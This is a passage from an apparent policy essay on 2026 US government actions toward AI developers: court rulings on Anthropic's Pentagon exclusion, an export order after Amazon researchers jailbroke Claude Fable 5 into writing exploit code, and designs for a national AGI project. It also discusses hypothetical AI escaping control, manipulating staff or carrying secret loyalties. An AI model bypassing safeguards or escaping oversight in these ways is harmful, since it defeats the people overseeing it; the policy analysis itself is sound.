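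The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. It agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy of AI safety and that the exclusion harmed the company, but it found no causal link between the advocacy and the exclusion. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces this part of the opinion. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a contract even though the company had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, and it kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay in January calling for safeguards on AI weapons. It acted only when Anthropic rejected the contract term. The majority considered Hegseth's insults a poor guide to whether his action was lawful, and it read his post as mainly about the refusal.

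Lin emphasised that the punishment came a day after Amodei criticised the government in public. Both courts were referring to the statement of 26 February, which was a refusal and a criticism at once, so its timing cannot show which of the two provoked the response. A company that had quietly refused the same term would make a useful comparison, but Hegseth had told Anthropic that its competitors never raised such concerns. The majority's point about the earlier years is stronger, because it shows that advocacy alone had not led to punishment. Refusing in public may still have brought a harsher response than refusing in private would have.

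The 2018 law normally requires notice before an exclusion but allows a delay when national security is urgently at stake. Anthropic argued that there was no real urgency. The majority held that any mistake was harmless, because the Pentagon sent its supporting materials on 19 March, Anthropic responded, and Hegseth refused on 3 June to reconsider. It also held that the Constitution allowed a hearing after the exclusion because the Pentagon needed to move quickly.

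The harmless-error reasoning is the less persuasive part. Hegseth had publicly called his decision "final" in February, so his refusal to change it in June is weak evidence of what he would have done if he had heard Anthropic first. The D.C. Circuit itself had been stricter in August, when the Chinese company Hesai challenged a Pentagon label. In a passage that Lin quoted, it declined to presume that an earlier chance to respond would have made no difference.

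Henderson thought the 2018 law did not authorise the exclusion, so she did not decide the question of speech. She read "manipulate" in light of the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and concluded that the law required deliberate subversion and deceit, so it did not cover "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government disliked. She warned that under the majority's reading, Anthropic's replacement would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

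### How far the rulings conflict

The courts do not contradict each other on the two procurement laws. Anthropic could be a person who manipulates a product without being an adversary bent on subversion. The D.C. Circuit wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition.

The two courts also reviewed different orders. Lin reviewed Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's ban on private dealings with Anthropic. The government conceded that Hegseth's ban had no statutory basis. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the removal of Claude from the Pentagon's own supply chain. Someone could reasonably think that the narrow exclusion was about a contract and that the wider measures were punishment.

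The courts applied different rules to different legal instruments, but their rulings still conflict over speech, because Lin found the formal designation retaliatory as well. Hegseth signed both determinations on the same day, based largely on the same memo, yet the courts disagreed about his reasons for signing them. They also disagreed about urgency. Lin saw none, since the Pentagon controlled when it would install any new version of Claude.

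For now, Claude remains excluded from the Pentagon's supply chain under the 2018 law, but Lin's ruling lifts the wider bans. The government had appealed her March injunction, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the same panel or the full D.C. Circuit. Anthropic argued in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and conflicts with Lin's ruling (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had explained which threats it had in mind (*Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018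 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

### The exclusion under the five tests

| Test | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Who is targeted | Fail | The "any lawful use" rule covered all AI contracts, but the bans named one company and attacked its views |
| Due process | Fail beforehand, partial afterwards | Anthropic got no hearing before the bans, but two independent courts heard its case |
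| End date | Fail | The exclusion was permanent, and the six-month limit applied only to phasing Claude out |
| Oversight by rivals | Weak | Congressional committees received letters without the explanation that section 3252 requires, and nobody outside the executive had a veto |
| Opposition and academic access | Mostly pass | The public could still use Claude, but Hegseth's ban on private dealings threatened some users' access |

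The tests don't fit this case well because the Pentagon was partly acting as a customer. A customer can drop one supplier without dropping the others, and doesn't need to promise to come back. If Hegseth had let the contract end, failing the first and third tests would have meant little. The results matter more because he and Trump used the government's power over other people's dealings with Anthropic.

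Taken literally, Hegseth's post would have stopped a university with a military research contract from paying for Claude. It could also have affected access to AI indirectly by making developers afraid to argue with the government. In a brief to Lin's court, 38 people who work in AI warned that the government's actions would discourage debate among the people best placed to understand how the technology could be misused.

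Congress did little with the information it had. Its committees did not ask Hegseth for the missing explanation, and the president's party controlled both houses. The courts were faster, at least in California, where Lin blocked the bans 17 days after Anthropic sued.

But Anthropic's protection depended heavily on which law Hegseth had cited. The designation under the law that requires an adversary failed in court, while the one under the law that covers "any person" survived. An official who can choose between such laws has a reason to use the broader one, whether his purpose is security or punishment. The trade association CCIA warned in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves other contractors unsure what might make them a supply chain risk.

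## The June 2026 order that took two AI models offline

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department lifted the order 18 days later. The order followed a specific technical finding, and within two weeks of issuing it the government had also asked Anthropic's main competitor to hold back a model. Both facts weigh against the view of many observers, who suspected the order was another punishment because Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court.

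### From a jailbreak report to a shutdown

Anthropic had released both models on 9 June. Mythos 5, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, went to a small group of organisations for defensive work. Fable 5, the public version, had extra safeguards against dangerous requests. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours testing those safeguards. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had approved the release.

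Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards. They got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, alerted the administration. Understanding AI's *The MAGA power struggle that could decide the fate of Anthropic* cites a Politico report that senior officials spent a "frantic" 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Amodei told them on a call that such a specific bypass was less dangerous than a broad one. They were not convinced, and the Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 that afternoon.

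The letter required a licence to export either model or to give access to any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. It threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. Officials described the jailbreak to Anthropic only verbally.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the government wanted to block Fable for Americans too, and knew that banning foreigners from using it would have that effect. This is plausible, since officials had just asked Anthropic to withdraw the model altogether.

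### Anthropic's reply and the return of the models

Anthropic complied but disputed the danger. It distinguished a narrow jailbreak, which unlocks one kind of behaviour, from a universal one, which unlocks a whole class of dangerous abilities. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable. The company argued that if a narrow one justified a recall, no developer could release a new model, because every safeguard in the industry has similar gaps.

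Anthropic gave more detail in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), after two weeks of work with the government and Amazon. Several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic ran these tests itself and wanted its product back on sale. However, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had also asked the government to lift the restrictions. Anthropic also reports that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, judged both the old and the new safeguards extremely strong.

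In a letter on 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and government agencies and their foreign employees, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Anthropic's own foreign employees also regained access. The letter did not mention Fable.

The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable came back the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists three conditions from Lutnick's letter: Anthropic had to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick could restore the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

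Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, to block the reported technique. It succeeded in over 99 per cent of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The order took no chips, but by the end of the dispute Anthropic had promised the government earlier access to important new models, staff to help test them and a "significant compute allocation" for research.

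### Whether using a hosted model counts as an export

Export controls usually apply to goods, software or technical information sent abroad. The Commerce Department can impose one on a single company with an "is informed" letter, which tells the company that it needs a licence. The department had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Here it cited a power from a 2018 law that covers emerging technologies essential to national security. An expert quoted by Reuters said the department had never used that power before.

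Giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". But the rules require a "release" of the technology. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes three things the government might claim to control: the model weights, the model's answers, and access to the running model.

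The rules fit model weights best. An engineer who handles the weights has the technology itself, so the government could plausibly require a licence for Anthropic's foreign engineers. But ordinary users only send text to Anthropic's servers and get text back, so they never receive the weights.

Some answers might count as controlled technology on their own, for example if they contained information needed to build cyberattack tools. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter imposed a licence requirement on the two models and did not identify any category of answers.

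The government's case looks weakest on the remaining issue, access. The department's 2016 rule states that potential access to technology is not a release, and the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these controls. It could reply that users can partly copy a model through distillation, by asking it a vast number of questions and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review counters that engineers can sometimes work backwards from an ordinary finished program to its source code, yet the rules don't treat sharing the finished program with a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

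In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted that existing law covered it. A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June. Rozenshtein nevertheless found the order's legal basis "facially plausible", unlike the Pentagon's case for excluding Anthropic.

The order's weak legal basis is not strong evidence of a bad motive, because Congress had not given the executive a clear power to recall an AI model. Even an official who honestly feared Fable would have had to stretch an existing law. The mismatch between the stated danger and the order's scope is a little more informative. The regulation cited in the letter concerns military intelligence in a defined set of countries, including China and Russia, but the order barred nationals of every other country as well.

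### A security scare or pressure on a critic

Several facts support the view that officials were improvising in response to a real finding. The warning came from Amazon, which had little reason to invent a problem because it has invested in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Officials asked for a voluntary withdrawal before they ordered one. An official told Axios that Fable needed to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, possibly within a few weeks. Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day, and the department lifted the order after the company blocked the technique.

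None of the settlement conditions that Reuters reported concerned the military use of Claude. If the order was mainly meant to make Anthropic give in to the Pentagon, the government ended it without getting what the Pentagon wanted. But it kept the threat of new controls, and "protocols" for future models could come to mean almost anything.

The first evidence for pressure is the choice of target. Three days after the order, Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. If Anthropic's tests were right, officials had left models on the market that could do everything in Amazon's report. Hegseth celebrated the order, writing of Anthropic's removal from the Pentagon that "every passing day proves why that was the right move." Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports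 that Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the order "baffling" because the same administration was willing to loosen controls on advanced chips for China.

Hegseth's remark is weaker evidence here than his insults were in the Pentagon case, because he signed that exclusion himself and this order came from another department. The government also had a fuller account of the danger than Anthropic's description suggests. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" operable and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. The cyber weapon claim is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's finding that even Haiku could write the same code, unless officials knew of something that neither side has published.

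OpenAI's GPT-5.6 provides a comparison that was missing from the Pentagon case. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released the model only to a small group of partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had planned an open launch and publicly called the change "bad news". *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an analysis from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, cites an Axios report of 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad release. OpenAI therefore waited 12 days, not much less than Anthropic's 18. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, concludes from the limits on GPT-5.6 that the government was not singling Anthropic out.

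The government's similar treatment of OpenAI doesn't completely answer the charge of favouritism. OpenAI got a request before its launch, while Anthropic got an order, with penalties, after Fable had reached the public. This could be because Anthropic had refused a request and OpenAI had not, but OpenAI had also just seen what could happen to a company that refused. And because critics had spent two weeks accusing the government of favouritism, officials had a reason to treat the next company similarly, whatever their original motive.

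On balance, a security scare explains how the episode began and ended, and how officials treated OpenAI, better than a plan to punish Anthropic does. The earlier dispute may still have made officials quicker to give up on persuasion. Nobody outside the talks can tell how officials would have treated a friendlier company that refused the same request.

### The early-access framework and the Super Intelligence Force

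Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed the executive order setting up the voluntary 30-day early-access scheme. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the planned period was 90 days until companies lobbied against it. The order explicitly did not make licensing mandatory, but after 12 June every developer knew that Commerce could pull a model from the market if talks failed. The scheme had moved some way from voluntary reporting towards conditional permission without any new law.

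The administration reportedly completed the details of this framework in early August but did not publish them. On 3 August five Democratic senators had asked for the standards it would use, its legal authority, and the process by which a company could receive notice, present technical evidence and appeal. In their letter, US Senate (2026), they accepted that the June order might have been a response to "real security concerns" and offered to receive secret material in a classified annex, so the need for secrecy would not justify a refusal to answer. Publishing the exact capabilities that trigger a restriction might help spies, but naming the official who hears appeals would not.

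Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that by 13 October it was still unclear which models the framework covered, who was allowed to read it and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

The White House has been more open about a separate agreement with the industry, which *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported on 29 September. A task force called the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, now oversees the agreement. One of its vice chairs is Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who wrote the memo justifying Anthropic's exclusion. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026)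 reported that at its first meeting, in October, the task force commissioned a report on AI risks and put Michael in charge of setting up an incident-reporting system.

In early December the group announced deadlines for the six companies in the agreement: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. By 31 December each must hire an outside safety auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each must have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. Stan notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026) that the pledges are voluntary and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

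Outside auditors could make it harder for a company to hide a dangerous model, and could give the government better evidence than a few verbal reports before it next restricts one. But the auditors would be checking the companies, and nothing in the announced commitments lets anyone check whether the government applies its restrictions fairly.

### The order under the five tests

| Test | Result | Reason |
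|---|---|---|
| Who is targeted | Mixed | The order named one company's models, but OpenAI accepted similar limits two weeks later |
| Due process | Fail | Anthropic could argue with officials, but it got no independent hearing and the letter gave few details |
| End date | Fail | Lutnick decided when to lift the controls and could restore them |
| Oversight by rivals | Fail | Nobody outside the executive had a veto, and senators were still asking for the rules in August |
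| Opposition and academic access | Mixed | Other AI models stayed available, but the order cut off foreign researchers and the later exceptions depended on a government list |

A fast-moving danger would excuse some of the order's due process failures. If Fable had really been giving attackers a dangerous new capability, a hearing before the order would have taken too long. But the department could have provided written evidence within days and let someone independent judge it. Instead, Anthropic had to negotiate with the same officials who had issued the order.

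The order barred all foreigners except permanent residents, including those living and working in the United States. That covered many visiting researchers and students, as well as engineers at Anthropic who might have helped fix the safeguards. Abroad, it cut off companies and public bodies that were using Mythos to find weaknesses in their own systems. The European Union had won access in early June after weeks of negotiation and lost it within days. Chatham House says the order also affected foreign government institutes that test AI models. Britain's institute had helped test Fable before launch, so the order shut out some of the people best able to check the official account of the danger.

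The partial release on 26 June raises a different problem, because the government approved a list of who could use the model. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration naming the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the Democratic National Committee. It offers no evidence that this happened, but under an unpublished framework the excluded party might not find out until after the vote.

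Oversight may soon improve. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies and their ties to the White House (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). From January, the president's opponents will be able to subpoena the framework, much as Truman's opponents gained access to the Atomic Energy Commission's secrets in 1947.

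Congress could also replace the improvised system with a law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that would each set up a regulator inside the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff, who signed the August letter, wants to require approval before release, which would in effect put the administration's current practice into law. The bipartisan SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies. It would give the commerce secretary emergency power to halt a model almost at once, while most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months.

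## Proposals for a single US government AGI project

The bills now before Congress would regulate AI companies but leave them separate. By contrast, a former OpenAI researcher predicted in 2024 that the US government would bring the leading developers together in one project to build AGI, and a congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project that same year. Neither had happened by early December 2026. But a president could already pool much of the country's frontier compute under a broad reading of the Defense Production Act, so the design of such a project matters even if Congress never votes for one.

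### The 2024 proposals and what followed

In *IV. The Project*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted a US government AGI project. He expected the government to become alarmed around 2026 or 2027, perhaps after an AI helped novices make bioweapons or hacked critical systems by itself. By 2027 or 2028, he expected a few hundred researchers to be working at a secure site with a trillion-dollar cluster. He did not think this required literal nationalization. The developers might "voluntarily" (his quotation marks) merge in a joint venture with the cloud companies and the government, and their relationship with the government would resemble Boeing's with the Pentagon.

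Aschenbrenner called this a forecast, but he also argued for it. He thought no private company could keep its model weights from Chinese intelligence, and that competing companies would not slow down when safety tests gave ambiguous results. He also thought consolidation would protect the country from a chief executive who might use superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, to overthrow the government.

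He trusted the courts, Congress and generals who refuse illegal orders more than the special governance structures of AI companies, which "collapsed the first time they were tested". That comparison is reasonable given how the two have performed so far. However, generals can restrain a president because the president needs them, and the AI in his proposal could do much of their work. He suggested involving Congress and having the Senate confirm key officials. Companies could pursue civilian uses once "the initial peril has passed", but he did not say who would decide that it had.

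Congress asks the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission to report on the security implications of trade with China, according to the cover letter to the commission's *2024 Executive Summary* (2024). The first of the 32 recommendations it made in November 2024 was a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, according to the news site MeriTalk. The commission wanted multiyear contracts for AI and cloud companies, and a "DX" rating for the project, the higher of the two priority levels for defence orders. The stated aim was to beat China, so safety was not the main justification.

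The *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) opens by proposing a single agency for export controls and sanctions rather than a single AGI project. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme for using AI in science, and compared its urgency to the Manhattan Project's. But the programme builds on the department's supercomputers and partnerships with companies, and leaves the AI developers independent.

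The government has gained influence over AI companies in other ways, through the June export order, early access to models and the industry accord. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* that Trump has also said he is open to partial public ownership. Aschenbrenner was right that officials would become much more involved after seeing what AI could do to computer security. But so far they have chosen to control separate companies, and his forecast could still come true by 2028.

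### How the Defense Production Act could pool compute

Rozenshtein (2026) explains the relevant powers in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*. The government routinely gives defence orders priority. The president can also require a company to accept an order, and can attach any conditions to an allocation that seem necessary for national defence. The government used the allocation power to ration metals during the Korean War but has rarely used it since.

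Suppose a cloud company has a million advanced chips and rents most of them to AI developers. The government orders time on 900,000 of them for a national AGI project. The company has to fill that order first, so its other customers share the remaining 100,000. If the government did this to every large cloud company, nobody outside the project could train a frontier model, even though the companies would still own all their chips. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) calls this a "de-facto ban" on outside training and adds that experts dispute whether it would work without the agreement of Congress or the courts.

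The legal position depends on what the government asks for. Cloud companies already sell computing time, so an order for more of it is relatively easy to defend. A developer that uses its cluster only for its own models could argue that it doesn't sell computing time, and the Commerce Department's rules normally let a company refuse a priority order for something it doesn't supply, although the department can direct otherwise. An order to hand over model weights, or to retrain a model for the project, looks even more like a demand for a new product. Forced retraining might also violate the developer's freedom of speech, if courts treat training choices as expression.

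The Act's priority powers also exclude employment contracts, so a president could use them to fill a cluster with the project's work but not to make a company's researchers join the project.

The scale of consolidation is another problem for the government, because the Supreme Court has recently been sceptical of presidents who claim vast economic powers from ambiguous wording. It struck down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs on that basis. Redirecting a whole industry's compute would require a much broader claim of power than putting government orders ahead of other customers'. But the Defense Production Act is explicitly a law about directing the economy, so a president who used it could say that Congress had authorised the action, which Truman could not say when he seized the steel mills. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026),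 the president must also find that a material is scarce and essential, and that the government can't meet its defence needs without serious disruption to the civilian market. Advanced chips could plausibly qualify.

A president may not need to win these arguments. Rozenshtein quotes James Baker, a former military appeals judge, as saying that in some cases "the availability of potential authority is sufficient leverage." Hegseth's threat to use the Act against Anthropic did not work, and Lawfare reported that the administration had apparently dropped it by the end of the week. But several companies threatened together might agree to merge. Because the merger would be voluntary on paper, a court might have no order to review.

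### A sunset clause that Congress keeps renewing

Most of the Act's powers expire unless Congress renews them, which it has done at least 53 times since 1950, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending. The powers have lapsed at least twice in the past 40 years, from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in October and November 2025. The 1990–91 lapse spanned all the fighting in the Gulf War, so the powers can expire even when that is inconvenient for the president. Still, the Act was written for the Korean War and has lasted more than 75 years, largely because renewing it was easier each time than deciding what should replace it.

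If the Defense Production Act lapses, agencies cannot place new priority contracts but can arguably still place orders under existing ones, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. A project that already had a large, flexible contract might keep its compute after the Act expired. Anyone who wants an end date for a national AGI project should put it in the contracts too.

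In August 2026 the Congressional Research Service gave 30 September as the next expiry date for the Defense Production Act powers. A House committee had voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would extend them to 2031 but limit the priority powers to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. This limit would be fairly weak, because the president could declare the national emergency. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) complains that administrations of both parties have kept widening the meaning of national defence.

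### Whether the owners would be paid

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (Somin, 2026) argues that taking half of the AI companies' shares would violate that requirement. An order under the Defense Production Act is harder to classify as a taking, because the owners would keep their shares and chips. Congress let the Act's separate power to requisition property expire in 1953, so the Act no longer gives the president a clear way to take ownership of a cluster.

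Older wartime cases suggest that some companies would fare much better than others. In 1917 the government requisitioned all the electricity a Niagara Falls company could generate, and cut off water that a paper mill had a right to use. The Supreme Court held in *International Paper Co. v. United States* (1931) that the government had to pay the mill. If the government filled a cluster with its own work, the owner would have a similar claim unless the order provided for a fair price.

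AI developers that rent their compute might get no compensation. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), a customer lost a valuable contract to buy steel because the government had requisitioned the steelmaker's output. The Court refused compensation because the government had frustrated the contract without taking it. A developer would have to argue that its lease is more like the mill's right to water than the customer's right to buy steel. It might not be able to sue the cloud company either, because the Defense Production Act protects companies that break contracts to obey orders issued under it. That protection has no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*.

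A developer that the government merely ordered to stop training would also have a weak case. In 1942 the government closed gold mines to free workers and equipment for the war, and in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958) the Court held that the government owed the owners nothing because it had not taken over the mines. But the Court ruled in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984) that trade secrets can be property, so a developer could seek payment if officials copied its weights, even if it kept the originals.

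Compensating companies would make a takeover fairer but not necessarily harder. The president would be spending public money, and courts can order payment from a standing fund without a new vote in Congress. A company could wait years to win a large sum while the government kept using its compute.

### Hastings-Woodhouse's seven safety features

Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse wrote her proposals for a project that the government had already decided to create, and she does not argue for or against creating one. She is mainly concerned with preventing an accident, misuse or loss of control over the AI, and she leaves the danger of concentrated power outside her scope. A government might still adopt the features she proposes as evidence of its good intentions, so it is useful to see how far they would help against a president with other motives.

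Her first feature is a system for getting warnings to leaders. Technical teams would report at regular intervals, whenever they increased a model's training compute by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous ability. The system is partly modeled on a 1959 emergency intelligence system that, in its first year, cut the time for critical news to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one hour. Staff could also dissent anonymously through a representative, have an expert panel review the complaint, and appeal. These steps would give individual staff some due process, but the system would contribute less to oversight by rivals, since the warnings would go to the project's board, named executive officials and two internal teams. Her proposed whistleblower protections focus on catastrophes, so someone who saw officials using a model against a political party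 might have to rely on other laws.

The pause protocols would let any member of the technical staff stop a training run at once through a designated colleague, who would have no contact with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people, with the board making the final decision. The president could also order a halt. The technical teams would have to make a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the next step is safe, before starting to train a model, after the first phase of training, before using the model internally and before giving it more access. A supermajority of the board would have to agree each time. None of this directly addresses any of the five tests, because a perfectly controllable model could pass every checkpoint and still help its owner rig an election.

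The board, her third feature, comes closest to oversight by rivals. Congress would give a civilian board of technical experts binding power over the most important training and research decisions. She suggests appointing it like the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, whose five members the president nominates and the Senate confirms, with no more than three from one party. The president's party could still have a majority under that limit. Hastings-Woodhouse does not say how large the supermajority for major decisions should be, but a two-thirds requirement on a five-member board would mean four votes, at least one of them from outside the president's party.

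Party balance helps only if members can keep their seats. In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which is another of her models for the board. Hanson said he was dismissed without cause. The board would also judge only whether a system was technically safe. She leaves decisions about strategic use to others to limit the board's power, so the opposition's appointees could block an unsafe system but not the abusive use of a safe one.

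The fourth feature is audits. She proposes a specialised inspector general and a separate team to estimate the project's risks. The Pentagon's inspector general already reports to Congress twice a year, and the defence secretary must publish the unclassified findings within 60 days. If the new office worked the same way, it would give opposition members information that the board might not. But the president could dismiss the new inspector general, as Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025, including the Pentagon's.

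The fifth feature is a geopolitics division to track foreign AI projects and plan for crises. Hastings-Woodhouse wants it separate from the people building AGI, so that they can't exaggerate Chinese progress to justify going faster. This would make a false claim of emergency harder to sustain, but it meets none of the five tests. The division would also plan for an "internal coup" by people within the project, and the responses might include shutdowns or military intervention. She suggests putting the division in the Defense Department, where its plans could work well against a rogue engineer but probably not against the president.

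She would also have a national laboratory develop ways to verify international limits on AI, such as chips that block forbidden training. This sixth feature could eventually let other countries check what the project was doing, a strong form of oversight by rivals. The laboratory would do this work outside the most secret part of the project and could involve foreign researchers. But the technology may take years, and the feature gives no one the right to inspect the project in the meantime.

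Finally, a plan for automated research would limit how much authority AI systems have over AI development and how much they can speed it up. If AI made research 30 times faster, she reasons, people might need 30 times as many hours to review it. No test covers this requirement directly, but without it an overseer who met the other four could still fall months behind the research.

| Test | What the seven features provide | What they leave open |
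|---|---|---|
| Who is targeted | Nothing | Which companies lose their compute, and whether the president's allies are exempt |
| Due process | Appeals for dissenting staff | Hearings and compensation for owners |
| End date | An option to abandon the race and a plan for the period after AGI | Any date for ending the project or returning compute |
| Oversight by rivals | Limits on one party's seats, if Congress copies the nuclear board, and audits | Protection from dismissal, and any say over political uses |
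| Opposition and academic access | Experts from outside groups could join the board or audit team | Access to models for opposition parties, journalists and universities |

Some of the features would still be hard for a president in a hurry to accept. Hastings-Woodhouse concludes that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing safety case for very advanced models, so following her rules would probably mean long pauses. Accepting them would be some evidence that the government cared about safety, but weaker evidence about whether it planned to give up control afterwards.

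### Why one project could be worse than several

In the Forethought research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examine the decision to merge the projects, which Hastings-Woodhouse takes as given. They conclude that merging is probably a bad idea, but with great uncertainty.

Their main objection to a single project is that it would concentrate power. Competing developers have the skill to notice when a rival is misusing its models, and an incentive to expose it. They also have to sell their best models to keep up with each other, which gives the public access to capable AI. A single project would have no rivals to expose misuse or push it to sell its best models. It would also be closer to the government, since a president can't be equally involved with several companies at once. And with fewer outside experts checking its models, someone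 could more easily give them a secret loyalty, meaning a hidden tendency to serve one person or group.

Congress could write rules to replace some of what competition provides, such as requiring the project to sell access or banning it from lobbying and investing in the media. But someone would have to enforce these rules, because the project would have no competitors to lose customers to if it stopped selling its best model. Hadshar and Davidson had not seen any design they trusted to survive once the project became very powerful.

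Merging would reduce competition between Western companies, but they think regulation could do much of that too. The effect on a race with China is harder to predict. Suppose the United States would reach AGI in 24 months and China in 30. If pooling all the compute cut the American time to 18 months and China did not react, the US lead would double from six months to 12, leaving more time for safety work near the end. If China responded by pooling its own compute and finished in 22 months, the lead would fall to four. Bureaucracy could also make a merged project slower than expected. And if politicians had created the project to beat China, they might find it harder to pause even with a long lead.

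The security case is similarly mixed. A single project would be a more tempting target, and a large enough one might have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate companies would have had. The government could also help secure several companies without merging them. They think a merger would probably protect weights better against less capable thieves than against China, which would have the resources and an even stronger reason to steal them.

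Critics object that this gives too little weight to the risk of losing control of the AI. A dictator can use a monopoly on AI only if the AI obeys. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend) below 10 per cent. They acknowledge that many others put it higher and that they have not modelled the trade-off.

The number of projects could greatly affect the risk of catastrophe. Suppose each project has a 5 per cent chance of building an AI that escapes control and causes a catastrophe, and that these chances are independent. With *n* projects, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, or about 23 per cent for five projects. A single project would then be safer unless merging raised its own risk above 23 per cent. But the chances are unlikely to be independent, because developers use similar methods. If all five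 would fail for the same reason, merging them would not change the risk. The calculation also assumes that a merged project would be as careful as the separate ones, which is doubtful if its purpose is to win a race.

The argument against a merger depends partly on whether someone fears losing control of AI more than they fear dictatorship. A person who thinks loss of control is likely, and that only a single authority would stop development in time, could reasonably accept a greater risk of dictatorship, but would still have a reason to limit what that authority could do with its AI.

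### Restricting a single project to pre-training

One suggestion in Forethought's note would do this by splitting the work. Pre-training, the first stage of a conventional training run, uses most of the compute. Developers then adapt the model for particular tasks and build products around it. A central project could do only the pre-training and safety tests, then share models nearly as capable as its best with several private companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell them.

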